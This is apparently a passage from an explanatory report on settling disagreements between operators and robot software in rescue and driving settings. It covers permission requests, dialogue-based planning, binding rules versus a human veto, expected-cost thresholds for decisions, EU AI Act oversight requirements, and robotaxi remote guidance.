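Another remedy is to give the software information about the operator. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes software that takes account of the operator's state and intentions, and ranks these considerations by how critical they are. In simulation, it led to fewer conflicts and collisions than Chiou and colleagues' version. If the software recognised that an operator intended to read a sign, it would not need to take over.

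The simplest remedy is for the robot to ask the operator before acting. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes an early trial at the Idaho National Laboratory in which a stuck robot automatically began to free itself. This confused operators and led to "a fight for control", so the researchers made the robot request permission first. Asking works for a stuck robot because a delay does little harm, but a robot sliding towards a drop can't wait for an answer.

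### When the robot drives and the person directs

The Idaho team also tested which partner should do most of the driving. At a science exposition, they gave 107 visitors (average age 14) one minute to find five objects with a real robot. Some visitors drove while the robot only prevented collisions. For the others, the robot drove itself but yielded temporarily whenever the person moved the joystick.

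People found an average of 2.87 objects when the robot drove and 2.35 when they drove. *I call shotgun!* (Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues, 2004), which appears to describe the same trial, reports that results were best when people concentrated on the search and gave only occasional direction. The temporary override may have helped, because people could redirect the robot without taking over the driving and handing it back.

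None of the visitors had practised, so the trial compared software with beginners. An expert might have driven better than the robot. The beginners also had to drive, work the camera and search at the same time, so any help with driving would have been valuable.

A later experiment reduced the burden on each person by using 20 teams of six, with two people responsible for driving, two for navigation and two for the camera. The teams took an average of 467 seconds to find three mannequins when the robot did most of the driving, and 641 seconds when the human drivers did. The advantage of letting the robot drive therefore did not depend on one person being overloaded. Some drivers came to trust the robot's choices over their teammates' and refused to turn when told to, so a machine partner can also cause disagreements between people.

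### Settling a disagreement by dialogue

Partners who have time can exchange reasons. Azhar and Sklar (2016), in *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*, had 60 people search for objects with a robot that had too little energy to visit every room. Each person worked with two versions of the robot, one that obeyed and one that discussed the plan first. About half used real robots and the rest simulated ones.

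The discussion followed fixed rules, and people chose their replies from a menu. The software kept a record of its own beliefs and of what it took the person to believe, which determined the kind of dialogue:

- If only one partner had the relevant information, the other asked for it.
- If neither had it, they looked for the answer together.
- If they held opposite beliefs, one tried to persuade the other.

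In one case, the software planned to visit the rooms in the order 4, 5, 6, 3, while the person wanted 3, 4, 6, 5. The screen showed that the plans conflicted and offered three replies: agree, disagree or ask why. The person asked why, learned that the software's route had a lower cost, and agreed. If the person had still disagreed, the robot would have followed the person's plan.

When people and the robot discussed the plan, they spent longer planning but less time searching, the robot travelled less far, and the teams scored higher. The reported test results correspond to planning times about 1.4 standard deviations longer and scores about 0.7 standard deviations higher. People also trusted the robot more when it discussed the plan, and did not find the work more mentally demanding.

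The dialogue may not explain all of the benefit. Only the version that discussed its plans showed people an efficient order for visiting the rooms, while people using the obedient version had to plan from a map without distances. Displaying the best route might have worked as well as arguing for it. The conversation about the route also took place before the robot moved, so the method is better suited to choosing a robot or a route than to resolving a conflict over the controls.

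### A binding rule or a human veto

A binding rule can be more accurate than leaving the decision to the operator. In the experiment with a simulated machine, MCS did better than people's own final choices, and people often reject advice that is better than their own judgement. A rule is also quick, because nobody has to argue.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the operator or the automation should have final authority, and Jiang and Odom (2018) describe both positions in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*. Under the principles of human-centred automation, the operator has final authority, and only the operator may decide when the automation changes. Moray and colleagues argued that the automation must have final authority when time is critical. Baker and Yanco gave another reason to doubt the human-centred view, noting that operators rarely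 change a robot's level of autonomy, even when doing so would improve performance. In Chiou and colleagues' system, however, operators switched about ten times per run.

Authority can also differ from one kind of decision to another. Jiang and Odom propose software that follows the operator's commands, takes control or hands it back depending on the task and what the operator seems to be doing. Separate permissions let it steer around obstacles and move on when the operator has spent too long searching one area. A crew could reasonably grant the first permission and refuse the second, because there is time to discuss whether to end a search but not whether to avoid a collision.

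One argument for giving the operator a veto is that the law holds a person responsible for what a robot does, which is why Azhar and Sklar let the person's plan prevail. If a rule overrules the operator, the operator can hardly answer for the result, so whoever imposed the rule would have to. An organisation can still impose a binding rule, but it has to accept that responsibility before the mission starts.

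Unusual situations are a stronger reason not to leave every decision to a rule, because its designers can't list everything an operator might notice. Even the goal can change partway through a task, as with the hazard signs. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a compromise in which users limit what the software may do without specifying every action. For example, an operator might forbid the robot from entering one flooded corridor and let the rule settle everything else.

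### When one mistake costs more than the other

MCS picks the answer that is more likely to be right. This is the best policy only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a crew must decide whether a robot has enough charge to search one more room and return. If the machine is 80% sure that it does and the operator is 60% sure that it doesn't, MCS sends the robot to search the room.

If both partners report true probabilities and have independent evidence, multiplying their odds gives a 73% chance of a safe return. Suppose that losing the robot counts as a loss of 10 units and needlessly skipping a room as a loss of 1. Sending the robot in has an expected loss of 0.27 × 10 = 2.7, while skipping the room has an expected loss of 0.73 × 1 = 0.73, so the crew should skip it.

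| Situation | Chance of return | Expected cost of going | Expected cost of skipping | MCS | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners disagree | 73% | 2.7 | 0.7 | Go | Skip |
| Both say the charge is enough | 86% | 1.4 | 0.9 | Go | Skip |
| Partners disagree, but someone has heard a voice in the room | 73% | 2.7 | 3.6 | Go | Go |

If L is the cost of losing the robot and M is the cost of missing the room, the robot should go only when its chance of returning is above L / (L + M). With L = 10 and M = 1, this threshold is 91%. The second row shows that MCS can go wrong even when the partners agree, because the risk may still be too high when both are fairly confident. In the third row, a possible survivor raises M to 5, which lowers the threshold to 67%.

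This is an argument against using MCS alone, but it doesn't show that a person must have a veto. Designers could build the consequences of each error into a binding rule. But these consequences change during a mission, and the operator may be the first to know. A veto that lets the operator stop the robot but never send it would give the right result in the first row and the wrong one in the third. Letting the operator update the consequences in the rule would deal with both cases, if there is time to enter the changes.

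### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and stop it safely.

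This article doesn't cover every robot system. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Its list of high-risk uses includes software for dispatching emergency services but doesn't specifically include choosing between two robots. Software that keeps a machine safe can also count as high-risk.

As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Designers need to check which dates now apply to their system.

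A rule that always binds the operator would probably not satisfy Article 14, because an operator who can influence the result only by giving a confidence rating cannot disregard it. A default rule has a better chance if the operator can suspend it or reverse its choice before the robot is committed. The words "appropriate and proportionate" may also allow some automatic actions that are too fast for anyone to review, such as braking before a collision.

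### Robotaxis that ask for advice

Some robotaxi companies reverse the advice setting, so that a person advises and the machine drives. In a 2024 blog post about what it calls fleet response, Waymo compares the service to phoning a friend. When a car encounters a confusing scene, it can send a question to a person, who looks at the camera views and answers or suggests a path. The software takes the suggestion into account but stays in control of the car. Zoox describes its remote guidance similarly.

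Letting the car steer while a remote person answers its questions suits the delay in the connection. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about two metres in 150 milliseconds, so a remote driver's corrections would always arrive late, but an answer about whether a lane is closed is still useful several seconds later. The car must be able to stop safely while it waits, as a rescue robot often can.

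A rescue crew would have less reason than a robotaxi company to trust the software with the final decision. Robotaxis drive on roads that their companies have mapped and tested, but a rescue crew can't test its robot in a collapsed building beforehand. In describing their systems, the robotaxi companies also don't say how often the software rejects a person's suggestion, or whether the software or the person turns out to be right.
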